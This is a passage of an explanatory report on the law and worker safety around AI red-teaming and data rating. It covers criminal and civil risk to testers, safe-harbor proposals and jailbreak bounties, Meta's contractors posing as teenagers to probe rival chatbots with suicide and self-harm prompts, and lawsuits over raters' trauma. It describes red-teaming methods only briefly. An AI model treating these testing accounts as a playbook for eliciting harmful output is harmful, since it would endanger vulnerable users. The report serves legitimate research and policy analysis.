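The U.S. Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability", a term that may not cover a chatbot's racist answer. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it.

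Longpre and colleagues argue that legal uncertainty pushes researchers toward less important problems. A tester might try mild attacks instead of dangerous ones, or test only text because images could cause more trouble. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who were too worried to start. It shows that some researchers are nervous, but not how much testing the law has prevented.

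The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorized access a crime, and Parliament wrote it without a defense for good-faith research.

### When a successful test is a crime

Testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material is the hardest case. If the model refuses, the tester has no illegal image, but a prosecutor might still call the request an attempt. If the model produces the image, the tester has exposed a serious flaw but may have committed a serious crime in the process. The developer's consent makes no difference, because the law does not protect these images as the developer's property.

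U.S. federal law bans knowingly possessing child pornography, and the definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child. Someone charged with possession has a defense if he had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That could help a tester who received one by accident, but not one who set out to collect a hundred for a measurement. The statute contains no general exception for safety testing. Lawyers dispute how far the Constitution allows prosecutors to punish private possession of wholly synthetic images, and a tester could be prosecuted before the courts settle the question.

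Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments write clear guidelines for this kind of testing and, where appropriate, protect it. They add that reliable protection against criminal charges may need a statute, and the United Kingdom has begun to create one.

### The United Kingdom's authorized testers

Making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is illegal in the UK, even if an AI model generates them. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (November 2025) acknowledged that this left companies "legally blocked" from testing their models for such material, or at significant legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or check that a repair had worked. The same problem affected tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without the subject's consent.

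The government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize particular people or organizations to run these tests. An authorized tester would have a defense to the relevant image offenses. Ministers could attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw the authorization. A tester who broke the conditions might commit a new offense punishable by a fine. The minister who explained the plan to the House of Lords promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) named the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks abuse images online, as a possible tester.

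The memorandum describes a defense to criminal charges, which allows an authorized organization to test but doesn't require developers to give it access, although MLex also reported that developers would face new obligations. The defense covers only offenses involving prohibited material, so an authorized charity that tested a company's model without the company's permission could still breach its terms of service.

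The bill became law on April 29, 2026, but according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only certain provisions came into force on June 29. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the testing defense as a power for ministers to permit relevant organizations to do this work. Ministers must first make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The defense therefore protects nobody until those regulations exist and a minister has authorized a tester.

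Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes it an offense to possess software made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The section was not yet in force in late July 2026. Once it is, a researcher who downloads one of these programs to study it could commit the offense even if she never generates an image. She would have a defense if she could prove that she was preventing, detecting or investigating crime, but she might have to do so in court after being charged. The communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defenses. The factsheet indicates that ministers can also use the testing defense to let approved organizations possess such software.

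The need for testing is hard to dispute. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, and the increase reported in the factsheet implies that it found about 13 the year before. Offenders made some of this material with models they had adapted themselves, which testing mainstream products would not have stopped. But some of the guides offenders share explain how to misuse a mainstream generator.

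### What a safe harbor promises

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action or loss of access. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two promises voluntarily.

The first is a legal safe harbor. The developer would promise not to sue a tester who follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any terms of service that forbid the test. In return, the tester would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. (How evaluators should publish their findings is a separate question.)

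The second is a technical safe harbor, which is meant to protect researchers' accounts. A promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher whose account has been closed. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith testers, let suspended testers appeal, and reinstate anyone it had suspended wrongly. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, much as the University of Michigan did for outside researchers who wanted data from Meta's platforms.

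In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for conventional security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. A tester whose findings embarrassed the company would have had to trust it to judge her fairly. Longpre and colleagues want developers to give up that discretion, so that a tester could justify her conduct to a court if necessary.

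OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have also moved toward covering AI behavior. Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty for jailbreaks in August 2024. In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorized and not to sue over it. These changes help the testers they cover, but researchers without an invitation can't use a program like Anthropic's, and HackerOne's safe harbor has no effect until a developer adopts it.

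Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it. If a tester uses OpenAI's model through another firm's app, that firm can still close her account. A copyright owner whose work appears in the output can still sue her. Under the wording Longpre and colleagues propose, the developer would then "take steps to make known" that she had acted in good faith, which might help her in court but would not cover her legal fees.

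A developer also can't promise that nobody will prosecute, least of all over an abuse image.

### Meta's tests of rival chatbots

These limits mattered in practice for hundreds of contractors who tested other companies' chatbots for Meta. The magazine WIRED revealed the project in June 2026 after reviewing internal documents and interviewing five people familiar with it. According to Mint's account of the investigation, *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini*, Meta's contractor Covalen managed the work under the name "Cannes". The project was still active on April 21, 2026.

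The workers created accounts with false birthdates that made them appear to be under 18, as The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* also reports. They then sent prompts and images to the three chatbots and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round in August 2025 involved more than 45,000 prompts. One spreadsheet that WIRED saw contained 3,748 prompts, hundreds of them about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. One prompt was written as a 13-year-old who said that an adult neighbor had made her pregnant and asked where to get abortion pills. Another was written as a fifth-grader describing a classmate with a gun pointed at his mouth. The images included pills, knives and nooses.

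Meta called the testing a "responsible, industry-standard practice" for making chatbots safe and appropriate for young users. It said it does not train its models on the results of such comparisons. A company can learn something useful by checking how its rivals' chatbots answer a suicidal child. The internal documents did not show whether or how Meta used the replies.

Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the AI-testing organization Humane Intelligence, reviewed a sample of the prompts for WIRED and rejected the comparison with standard practice. She objected to the false child accounts, the scale and the secrecy, and warned that safety could become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". None of the three companies knew about the tests, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. Character.AI said the conduct violated its terms.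 Google said it had not authorized the testing but lacked the information to judge whether anyone had broken its terms. OpenAI was looking into the tests.

Meta's defense is about the project's purpose, but the workers worried about what could happen to them. One told WIRED that colleagues feared they might accidentally generate or save child sexual abuse material if a chatbot answered certain prompts. Another recalled people asking, "surely we are going to get in trouble for doing this?" The workers spoke anonymously because they didn't have permission to talk about the work.

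The contractors' legal risk depended on whether a case was civil or criminal. The contractors created the accounts, but a rival seeking damages would have more reason to sue Meta, which had commissioned the work and could afford to pay. Meta could also have agreed to cover the contractors' legal costs if they were sued. A criminal investigation would be more likely to start with the person who typed the prompt and saved the reply. An employer's instructions are not generally a defense to a crime, and a convicted contractor would have to serve any prison sentence personally.

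The risk of a criminal charge was probably small. A written reply is not an image, and the chatbots had safeguards against producing abuse images. Mint reports no charge or lawsuit against any contractor. But the workers routinely copied every reply into a spreadsheet, which could increase the risk they feared. If a chatbot unexpectedly produced an abuse image, a worker who copied it could have deliberately kept it.

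The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose would probably not have covered the project, even if Meta's motives were entirely good. The proposal requires testers to report flaws to the company whose system they tested, and Meta's rivals did not know their systems were being tested.

### Would criminals hide behind the same protection?

Anyone caught asking a chatbot for instructions to make a weapon could claim to be a researcher, so a broad safe harbor might protect the people the terms of service are meant to stop, or at least make developers hesitate before blocking them.

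Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do rather than what they call themselves. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose protection when a court or company examined the case. They cite an argument from an earlier proposal for social media research that such a safe harbor would enable no more misuse than having none. They add that account bans can discourage honest testers while malicious users keep exploiting the same flaws.

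This is convincing about lawsuits, because a court can examine someone's conduct months later. It is less convincing about blocking accounts, because a developer has to decide at once whether to block a suspicious user, and discovering bad faith later doesn't undo the copying of dangerous instructions. Vetting researchers in advance would reduce that danger, and Longpre and colleagues would also hold the institution that vouches for a researcher responsible for misuse of its access. But more thorough vetting makes it harder for an unaffiliated tester like Southen to get access.

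For most chatbot testing, legally protecting the wrong person would usually do limited harm, since someone who extracts a racist joke gains little. That favors wide protection with checks afterward. Stricter vetting makes more sense for weapons and child sexual abuse images, where one success can be dangerous or illegal. The UK has chosen to require approval in advance for abuse images, which will put outsiders at a disadvantage. An unauthorized researcher who accidentally discovers that a popular image generator produces such images will still have to decide whether reporting the flaw is worth admitting how she found it.

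## Who owes testers a duty of care

A rater whose work has made her ill may be able to sue for compensation, but she first has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, meaning a legal or moral obligation to take reasonable steps to protect particular people from foreseeable harm. That can be hard when she works for a platform or an outsourcing firm and the material comes from a developer she has never dealt with.

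### Negligence and workplace-safety law

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. In countries whose law grew out of English common law, including the United States and Kenya, someone who sues for it generally has to prove four elements:

1. Duty: the defendant owed her reasonable care.
2. Breach: the defendant did less than a reasonable company would have done.
3. Causation: the breach led to her injury.
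4. Damage: she suffered real harm, which for psychiatric injury often means a recognized illness and not just distress.

To establish causation, a rater has to prove more than that stories about torture gave her PTSD. She also has to show that she would probably have stayed well, or been less ill, if the company had taken the precaution it neglected, such as letting her skip the stories.

Courts often judge breach by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company is careless if it omits a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Suppose that letting raters skip violent passages would cut each one's risk of a serious illness by two percentage points, and that the illness costs $50,000. The formula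 would then require the precaution if it cost less than $1,000 per rater. Nobody has measured how much skipping passages reduces raters' risk, so a court would have to estimate it.

Workplace-safety law requires employers to control hazards before anyone gets hurt, and government inspectors enforce it. The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to protect employees from recognized hazards likely to cause "death or serious physical harm". That wording fits psychiatric injury poorly, and the duty doesn't extend to independent contractors. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires a business to protect people it doesn't employ from the risks its activities create. Those people could include outsourced raters, but a rater can't sue for a breach of this general duty and would depend on the regulator to act.

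American employees also have workers' compensation, insurance that pays for injuries at work without proof of fault. In return, they usually can't sue their own employer for negligence. An outsourced employee may therefore have more reason to sue the developer than the firm that hired her. An independent contractor gets no workers' compensation but can sue the platform.

### The argument for holding developers responsible

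Developers who commission a dataset of abusive text know what it contains before any rater opens it. They can foresee that reading it may injure someone, they choose the material and often the pace of work, and they can afford to reduce the danger. If all of that is true, it seems unfair for them to escape responsibility because another company employs the raters.

Foreseeability is the easiest part of a duty of care to establish for raters who handle abusive material every day. Researchers have found poor mental health among content moderators in several surveys, and former workers have sued over it since 2018. Sama paid its labelers a bonus because the text they labeled for OpenAI was explicit. A developer could more plausibly say that it didn't foresee moral injury in a red-teamer, since there is still little evidence of it.

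Control varies much more. Grace, the former Sama worker whom Arends interviewed, said that all the software she used, apart from timekeeping, was Meta's. Meta also recorded her productivity and breaks. OpenAI chose the passages for the labelers at Sama, but it says it set no productivity targets, which would mean it had less control than Meta. A developer has even less control over a specialist firm that designs its own attacks.

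The Sama contracts give some idea of what protection would cost. OpenAI paid $12.50 for each hour of work. For a labeler working five nine-hour shifts a week, one paid hour a week away from the text would have added $12.50, or about 2%, to a weekly bill of $562.50, plus the counselor's fee if she spent the hour in counseling. Halving the number of passages per shift would have cost far more. A developer could afford at least some of these measures, though the contracts don't show whether they work.

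The developer's first defense is that the supplier employs the testers. In California, a line of cases that began with *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993) gives this defense substantial support. Under these cases, a company that hires a contractor is generally not liable when the contractor's employees get hurt, because the contractor is responsible for their safety. Courts make exceptions when the hiring company keeps control over the work and uses it in a way that contributes to the injury, or when it conceals a hazard. The first exception might apply to a developer that set a pace leaving testers no time to recover, and the second to one that sent them images of abuse under a harmless label.

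If liability depends on control, a developer that requires its suppliers to limit daily exposure may take on more liability than one that asks no questions. The choice of material is a better basis for the duty, because a developer can't fully delegate that choice and still get the data it wants.

Developers and platforms can also argue that contractors accept the risk when they take the job. Courts have long been wary of this argument. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a man drilled rock while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew about the danger, but the House of Lords held that he had not agreed to bear the risk of his employer's negligence just by continuing to work. Many raters know less about their risks than he did, because they can't predict what the next item in the queue will contain. The argument is stronger against an outside expert who designs her own attacks, knows what she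 is likely to see and can stop without losing income she needs.

The hardest objection to answer is that something other than the work may have caused the harm. A rater with depression may also have money problems, a second job moderating pornography or a history of illness. The law does not require her work to be the only cause. In California, a negligence claim requires the defendant's conduct to have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, while workers' compensation generally requires work to be the main cause of a psychiatric injury. A rater with a pre-existing vulnerability can still win a negligence claim, though she may not be compensated for illness she would have had anyway.

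Zagi Kozarov, an Australian government lawyer, developed PTSD after working on sexual offense cases, many of them involving children. A trial judge awarded her about A$435,000, but an appeal court overturned the award because it was not convinced that she would have agreed to move to other work if her employer had offered. In *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), the High Court of Australia restored the award. Several of the judges thought the nature of the work made the danger obvious from the start, so her employer should not have waited for signs of illness.

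Kozarov had been an employee in one job for nearly three years. A rater who spent four months on a project and then moved to another platform would find it harder to prove which company's work made her ill. But a platform's task records could show exactly which passages she read and when, evidence that few other injured workers have.

### Facebook's settlement and the TikTok case

In 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated content at Facebook through a staffing company, filed a class action against Facebook in California, saying the work had given her PTSD. Facebook agreed in May 2020 to settle for $52 million. The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, none of whom Facebook employed directly. Each could receive at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000 in further damages. An equal split would have given each person about $4,600 before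 legal fees.

Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement did not decide whether it had owed the moderators a duty. But Facebook promised to change its moderation software and to require its contractors to give moderators better access to counselors. Those promises undermine the claim that a client has no power over conditions at its suppliers. The settlement also makes it hard for any developer that has bought similar work since 2020 to say that the danger was unforeseeable. The case concerned content moderators, so both points apply to raters only by analogy.

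Two TikTok moderators made a similar claim in *Young et al v. ByteDance Inc. et al* (2023). Telus International (now TELUS Digital) had hired them, but they sued TikTok for psychological harm and did not sue Telus. One had signed an agreement with Telus to take disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. She objected that Telus had offered the agreement on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis. According to *TikTok Failed to Mitigate Psychological Harm to Content Moderators*, the judge enforced it anyway, although TikTok had never signed it. The other plaintiff's claims continued.

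Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms* describes the ruling as a win for TikTok. A client can therefore benefit from a contract between its supplier and a worker, even though the supplier remains her employer. Arbitration may still compensate the worker, but its results are usually private and rarely help the next worker prove that a duty exists.

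### The class action against Scale AI

The closest American case for AI testers is *Schuster v. Scale AI*, which six contractors filed in federal court in California on January 17, 2025. They had worked on Outlier and sought to represent thousands of others. According to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure*, one plaintiff had to find an image for the category "Sex Related Crimes". She chose a picture of a woman with her arms tied and wrote prompts asking a model how to hurt the woman. Another plaintiff said she had to answer messages from real people who wanted to kill themselves. Scale AI called all of these workers "taskers", but the first plaintiff's work was closer to red-teaming than to moderation.

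The plaintiffs alleged nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and PTSD. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports in *Tasked with Troubling Content* that they also claimed moral injury and "institutional betrayal", the harm people suffer when an employer fails to respond properly to distressing conditions. They sued for negligence and under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other laws. That may be why Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content* says the case is about federal worker-safety law.

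Each of the six taskers said that Scale AI gave no warning before they started. They alleged that the promised counseling never arrived and that the company removed people who complained from projects or from the platform. These allegations are directly relevant to whether the company breached a duty of care, since a warning would have taken little effort. They also weaken any defense that the taskers had accepted the risk.

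Scale AI disputed the suit. Its spokesman told Inc. that training models to prevent harmful content was critical to safe AI. A good purpose can justify asking people to do dangerous work, but it doesn't explain a failure to warn them. The spokesman acknowledged that some projects involved "sensitive content", but said the company did not take on projects that might include child sexual abuse material. He also pointed out that courts had dismissed earlier cases by the plaintiffs' lawyers against technology companies, but those dismissals have no bearing on what happened to these taskers.

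The suit appears to have ended with Scale AI's $12.5 million settlement in April 2026. Because the settlement also covered claims unrelated to psychological harm, the total does not show what the psychological injuries were worth. The settlement also leaves open whether a platform owes contractors the same care as employees. According to Inc., the plaintiffs were training Meta's and Google's AI tools, but they did not sue either company, so the case could not have decided what those developers owed them.

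Separate lawsuits concern workers' contractor status. The same law firm sued Scale AI in December 2024 for allegedly misclassifying workers, and Morse (2026) reports a July suit alleging that another AI-training company wrongly treated thousands of students and others as contractors. California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent trade. A company that sells data labeling would struggle to show that labeling is outside its usual business.

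Raters who successfully argue that they are employees could gain a minimum wage and the protection of safety law. But their injury claims could then fall under workers' compensation, and they could lose the right to sue the platform for negligence. A rater with a serious injury might therefore do better in court as a contractor, even though contractors have fewer protections against getting hurt.

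### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Kenyan judges have gone further than American ones toward treating a technology company as the employer of outsourced workers, but only provisionally. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. Most of the other moderators went to court in March 2023, when Sama was dismissing them and Meta was moving the work to another firm, Majorel. They claim that the work damaged their mental health and that the companies blacklisted them from jobs at Majorel.

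In an interim ruling on June 2, 2023, labor court judge Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the "primary or principal employer" and Sama only its agent and manager, according to Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*. He reasoned that Meta "owned the job" and so had to provide the work. He also ordered Meta to provide psychological care (Mc Laughlin, 2023, *Kenyan Employment Court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*).

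The British campaign group Foxglove (2023) argued that the same reasoning, if confirmed at trial, could make OpenAI the "true employer" of its outsourced moderators. That is possible, but the facts differ. Facebook moderators spent their working days on Meta's platform, enforcing Meta's rules, while Sama's labelers prepared a dataset for OpenAI under short contracts. A court could reasonably find that Meta employed the moderators but OpenAI was only Sama's customer. OpenAI might still owe the labelers a duty of care under negligence law, which does not require an employment relationship.

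The 2023 ruling is also an uncertain precedent. The official law report of *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) carries a note that another court later reviewed it. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal decided two related appeals in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). Meta had argued that it was a foreign company with no operations in Kenya and that it did not employ the moderators, according to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The judges let the cases proceed. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that they did not uphold an order that had suspended the dismissals and required the companies to keep paying salaries. The judges decided that the moderators can sue Meta in Kenya, but not whether Meta owed them a duty or broke it.

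The moderators want $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental-health support. Meta said that it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide on-site support from trained practitioners. Those terms would help Meta show that it took reasonable care if contractors kept to them. But the terms also suggest that Meta knew the work could harm people and had the power to set conditions for it.

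These claims have not yet gone to a full trial. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, and in February 2026 the labor court postponed expected rulings, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the larger case was before the court again on October 19 and that the allegations were still unproven. One petitioner told allAfrica that the petitioners were receiving no mental-health care and that most of them were getting worse.

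Sama is liquidating, which makes the question of who must pay more urgent. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, complains that outsourcing leaves workers seeking compensation from a contractor, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* (Ngugi, 2026).

A newer Kenyan suit bears more directly on AI work. Thirty people are claiming 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) over violent and sexual material they handled for Meta, according to The Standard's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Their complaint covers work training Meta's AI on footage from its Ray-Ban camera glasses. A judgment could decide whether the reasoning about moderators also applies to people who prepare data for a model.

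### Voluntary standards

Lawsuits take years and come after the injury. Three voluntary frameworks are meant to improve conditions before workers are injured, though each leaves enforcement largely to the companies or depends on workers' bargaining power. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI developers, publishes guidance for companies that buy data work. ISO 45003, a 2021 guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, covers psychological health at work. In June 2025 an international alliance of content moderators' unions published protocols for safer moderation.

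| Framework | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's sourcing guidance | A local living wage, a trial run of each task, clear instructions and a way for workers to reach the client | The developer itself |
| ISO 45003 | Employers should identify psychological hazards, including traumatic events and excessive workloads, consult workers and reduce the risks | The employer; outside auditors can certify the broader safety system under a related standard, ISO 45001 |
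| Moderators' unions' protocols | Limits on exposure, an end to unrealistic quotas, lasting mental-health support, living wages and the right to organize | Unions, where they can win an agreement with the employer |

The Partnership on AI usefully addresses the developer, who decides what to buy, but its main recommendations concern pay, instructions and communication more than trauma. The unions' protocols deal most directly with trauma and speed. But they are written for moderators, and a contractor who works alone on a platform has little bargaining power to demand them.

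ISO 45001 defines a worker as someone whose work is under an organization's control, whether or not the organization employs them. A developer that adopted the standard and closely controlled the work of outsourced raters would have to include those raters in its system for managing risk. Adoption is voluntary, and certification shows that a company has such a system but doesn't show that its raters are well.

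These documents could still matter in court. A judge deciding what a reasonable company would have done may look at published standards, even if the defendant never signed up to them. Advice from employers' lawyers can serve the same purpose. The law firm Epstein Becker Green tells companies to warn people about the data, let them opt out of disturbing content and provide mental-health care. A company that took none of these precautions would find it hard to argue that nobody in the industry knew they were needed.

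### The European directive

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives some raters a new route to employee status. It covers companies that organize paid work at a customer's request, at least partly by electronic means, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the work must take place in the EU, but the platform can be based anywhere and can use an intermediary. Outlier probably fits this definition.

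According to Matheson's *The Gig Is Up* (2024), if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. For a rater, this could mean paid sick leave and an employer's ordinary health-and-safety duties. The platform would have to assess the risks of her work, which should include the content she reads. The directive also requires platforms to assess whether their automated systems endanger employees' mental health, so a timer that penalizes breaks could become a safety issue as well as a pay issue.

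A new EU directive will require platforms to explain their automated systems and give workers access to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. That could help a rater who loses her account after complaining about disturbing material. The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This protects raters from having software judge their moods, but it would probably also prevent a platform from using such software to spot a rater in distress and offer her a break.

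Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the December 2, 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) reports that Germany was one of eight countries that had not published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late governments to court and seek fines. Until their countries act, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Of the Outlier workers who brought the data-protection complaints, the one in Italy may already have the new employment rights, while those in Austria, France and the Netherlands have to wait.

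Laws passed late could also be weak. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warned that the Czech Republic might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protection in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

Even with a full set of national laws, the directive would not protect a labeler in Nairobi who works on a European company's model. It also places its main duties on the platform and any intermediary, so a developer that only buys ratings from Outlier would not become the rater's employer.

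### The international platform-work convention

On June 12, 2026, members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labor standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty covers online tasks such as data labeling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Governments that ratify it must promote a safe and healthy working environment for all platform workers, including contractors. Ratification would narrow the gap between contractors and employees in countries where safety law protects only employees.

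The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) also requires governments to prevent work-related diseases and other health injuries. Workers must also have the right to walk away, without unfair penalties, when they have good reason to think that the work puts them in "imminent and serious danger". A rater could try to rely on this right when she refuses a graphic passage, but it fits sudden dangers, such as a collapsing scaffold, better than psychological harm that builds up over months, which may be serious without being imminent. The general duty to prevent disease would probably help her more.

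Where a platform uses intermediaries, the treaty requires governments to decide which responsibilities fall on each company. This could stop a platform and a subcontractor from blaming each other. But the treaty defines an intermediary as a company between the platform and the worker, whereas an AI developer is usually the platform's customer. Countries may specify the responsibilities of "other relevant actors" in safety matters, so a government could give developers duties of their own, but the treaty doesn't require it to.

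The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after two countries have done so, so it can't bind anyone before mid-2027. Governments that run into substantial problems may exclude limited categories of workers. The conference also ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance. The United States voted against the convention and the United Kingdom abstained, so raters in those countries will probably have to rely on existing law for some time. Kenya's decision on ratification would matter more to people who label data in Nairobi, but if Kenya ratified, a platform could move the work to a country that had not.

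## Which protections work

Safety specialists rank protections in a hierarchy of controls, which usually has five levels: remove the hazard, replace it with something less dangerous, put a barrier between it and the worker, change how and when people work, and give each worker protective equipment. An employer with a noisy machine, for example, should first try to do without it, and should hand out earplugs only if some noise remains. Measures near the top tend to protect people better because they don't depend on everyone doing the right thing every day.

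Pendse and colleagues compare mental-health support for red-teamers to a firefighter's protective clothing. Protective clothing ranks last in the hierarchy of controls, so by that comparison counseling does too, although much of the advice for AI testers concerns counseling and similar help. Specialists developed the hierarchy mainly for physical dangers, and it may not fit psychological ones exactly. It is still a sensible order to follow, because people can't be disturbed by a story they never read.

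### Removing or replacing the material

Attack software and model graders (AI models that score another model's answers) can do part of the work in place of people. None of the studies discussed here measured whether testers' health improved after their employer introduced such tools, so the argument that automation protects testers is an inference.

How much an automated grader protects testers depends on which answers it judges without human review. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 test answers a week, 100 of them vile, and the grader clears the 900 harmless ones. The testers have 90% less to read, but they still read every vile answer. If their manager fills the spare time with more tests, they will read more vile answers than before. The grader reduces their exposure only if it also judges the clearly vile answers without showing them to anyone.

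Graders can also be inconsistent, so in practice a person has to look at the material. One worker told Zhang and colleagues about using AI to pick out the sexual terms in a list of 100. The worker ran the same prompt four times and asked how to reconcile the results if every run differed.

Someone also has to label the examples a grader learns from. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) make this point about moderation software in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*. They add that nightmares were reported even among people labeling news articles for a fairly harmless project at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which prepares language data for researchers. Sama's labelers read abuse so that OpenAI could build a detector. Automation can shift the harm to an earlier group of workers, although one set of labels may spare many others later.

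Employers can also reduce the material testers see without using any software, by ending a test once it has produced enough examples to show that a flaw exists. This works less well when the test is meant to measure how often the flaw occurs.

A team might replace the material with something milder, using text where it doesn't need images or giving testers prepared prompts so that they don't have to invent their own. *HateBuffer* (2025) introduces ways to modify hateful text before moderators read it. Such changes suit a rater who only has to recognize a category of abuse, but they work less well for a red-teamer if the exact wording determines whether the chatbot broke its rules.

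### Blurring, grayscale and muting

On-screen barriers have the best experimental evidence of any protection, but all of it comes from content moderation. In May 2019 Facebook began letting its moderators blur images and video or mute the sound. A psychologist at the company said that just having these settings helped moderators, because it gave them more control.

Google tested two such measures on its own moderators the same year. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* describes a trial on live review queues. Moderators worked with ordinary images for two weeks and then with grayscale or blurred ones for another two. They could switch back to color or hover over a blurred image to see the original.

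Das and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers each label nine images as sexual, graphic or safe. Some saw the images unblurred, and some saw them with a fixed medium or strong blur. Others could reduce a strong blur with a slider, or reveal small areas by clicking or hovering.

Lewitzka, Takarangi and their colleagues (2026) ran the largest, most rigorous and most recent test. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had crowdworkers judge 32 images, 24 of them disturbing. In the first study, they randomly assigned people to see ordinary, grayscale or blurred images. In the second, people chose the format themselves.

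| Test | People | Effect on mood | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, grayscale | 76 moderators | Positive mood rose; negative mood did not change | Moderators still flagged the most violent images effectively |
| Google, blurring | 37 moderators | Positive mood fell; negative mood did not change | Later papers disagree |
| Das and colleagues, fixed blur | About 100 crowdworkers per design | Positive mood similar to no blur | Fell by about 12 percentage points with medium blur and 27 with strong blur |
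| Das and colleagues, adjustable blur | About 100 crowdworkers per design | Positive mood higher with the slider | No significant change |
| Lewitzka and Takarangi, random assignment | 309 crowdworkers | No difference in mood or anxiety | Not a main outcome |
| Lewitzka and Takarangi, free choice | 365 crowdworkers | No benefit from blurring or grayscale | Not a main outcome |

The results show fairly clearly that blurring images makes people less accurate only when they can't remove the blur. The results on mood are much less encouraging. Google's moderators knew what had changed and the study had no comparison group, so the grayscale result may partly reflect an expectation that it would help. In the Das experiment, each person saw only a few disturbing images.

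Lewitzka and Takarangi also measured intrusive memories, which matter more for trauma than a brief change in mood. After the task, participants read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. People who had seen blurred images reported about 42% more of these memories than people who had seen unblurred ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 6% fewer to more than twice as many. Most participants in the blurred group also said they tried hard to imagine the missing details.

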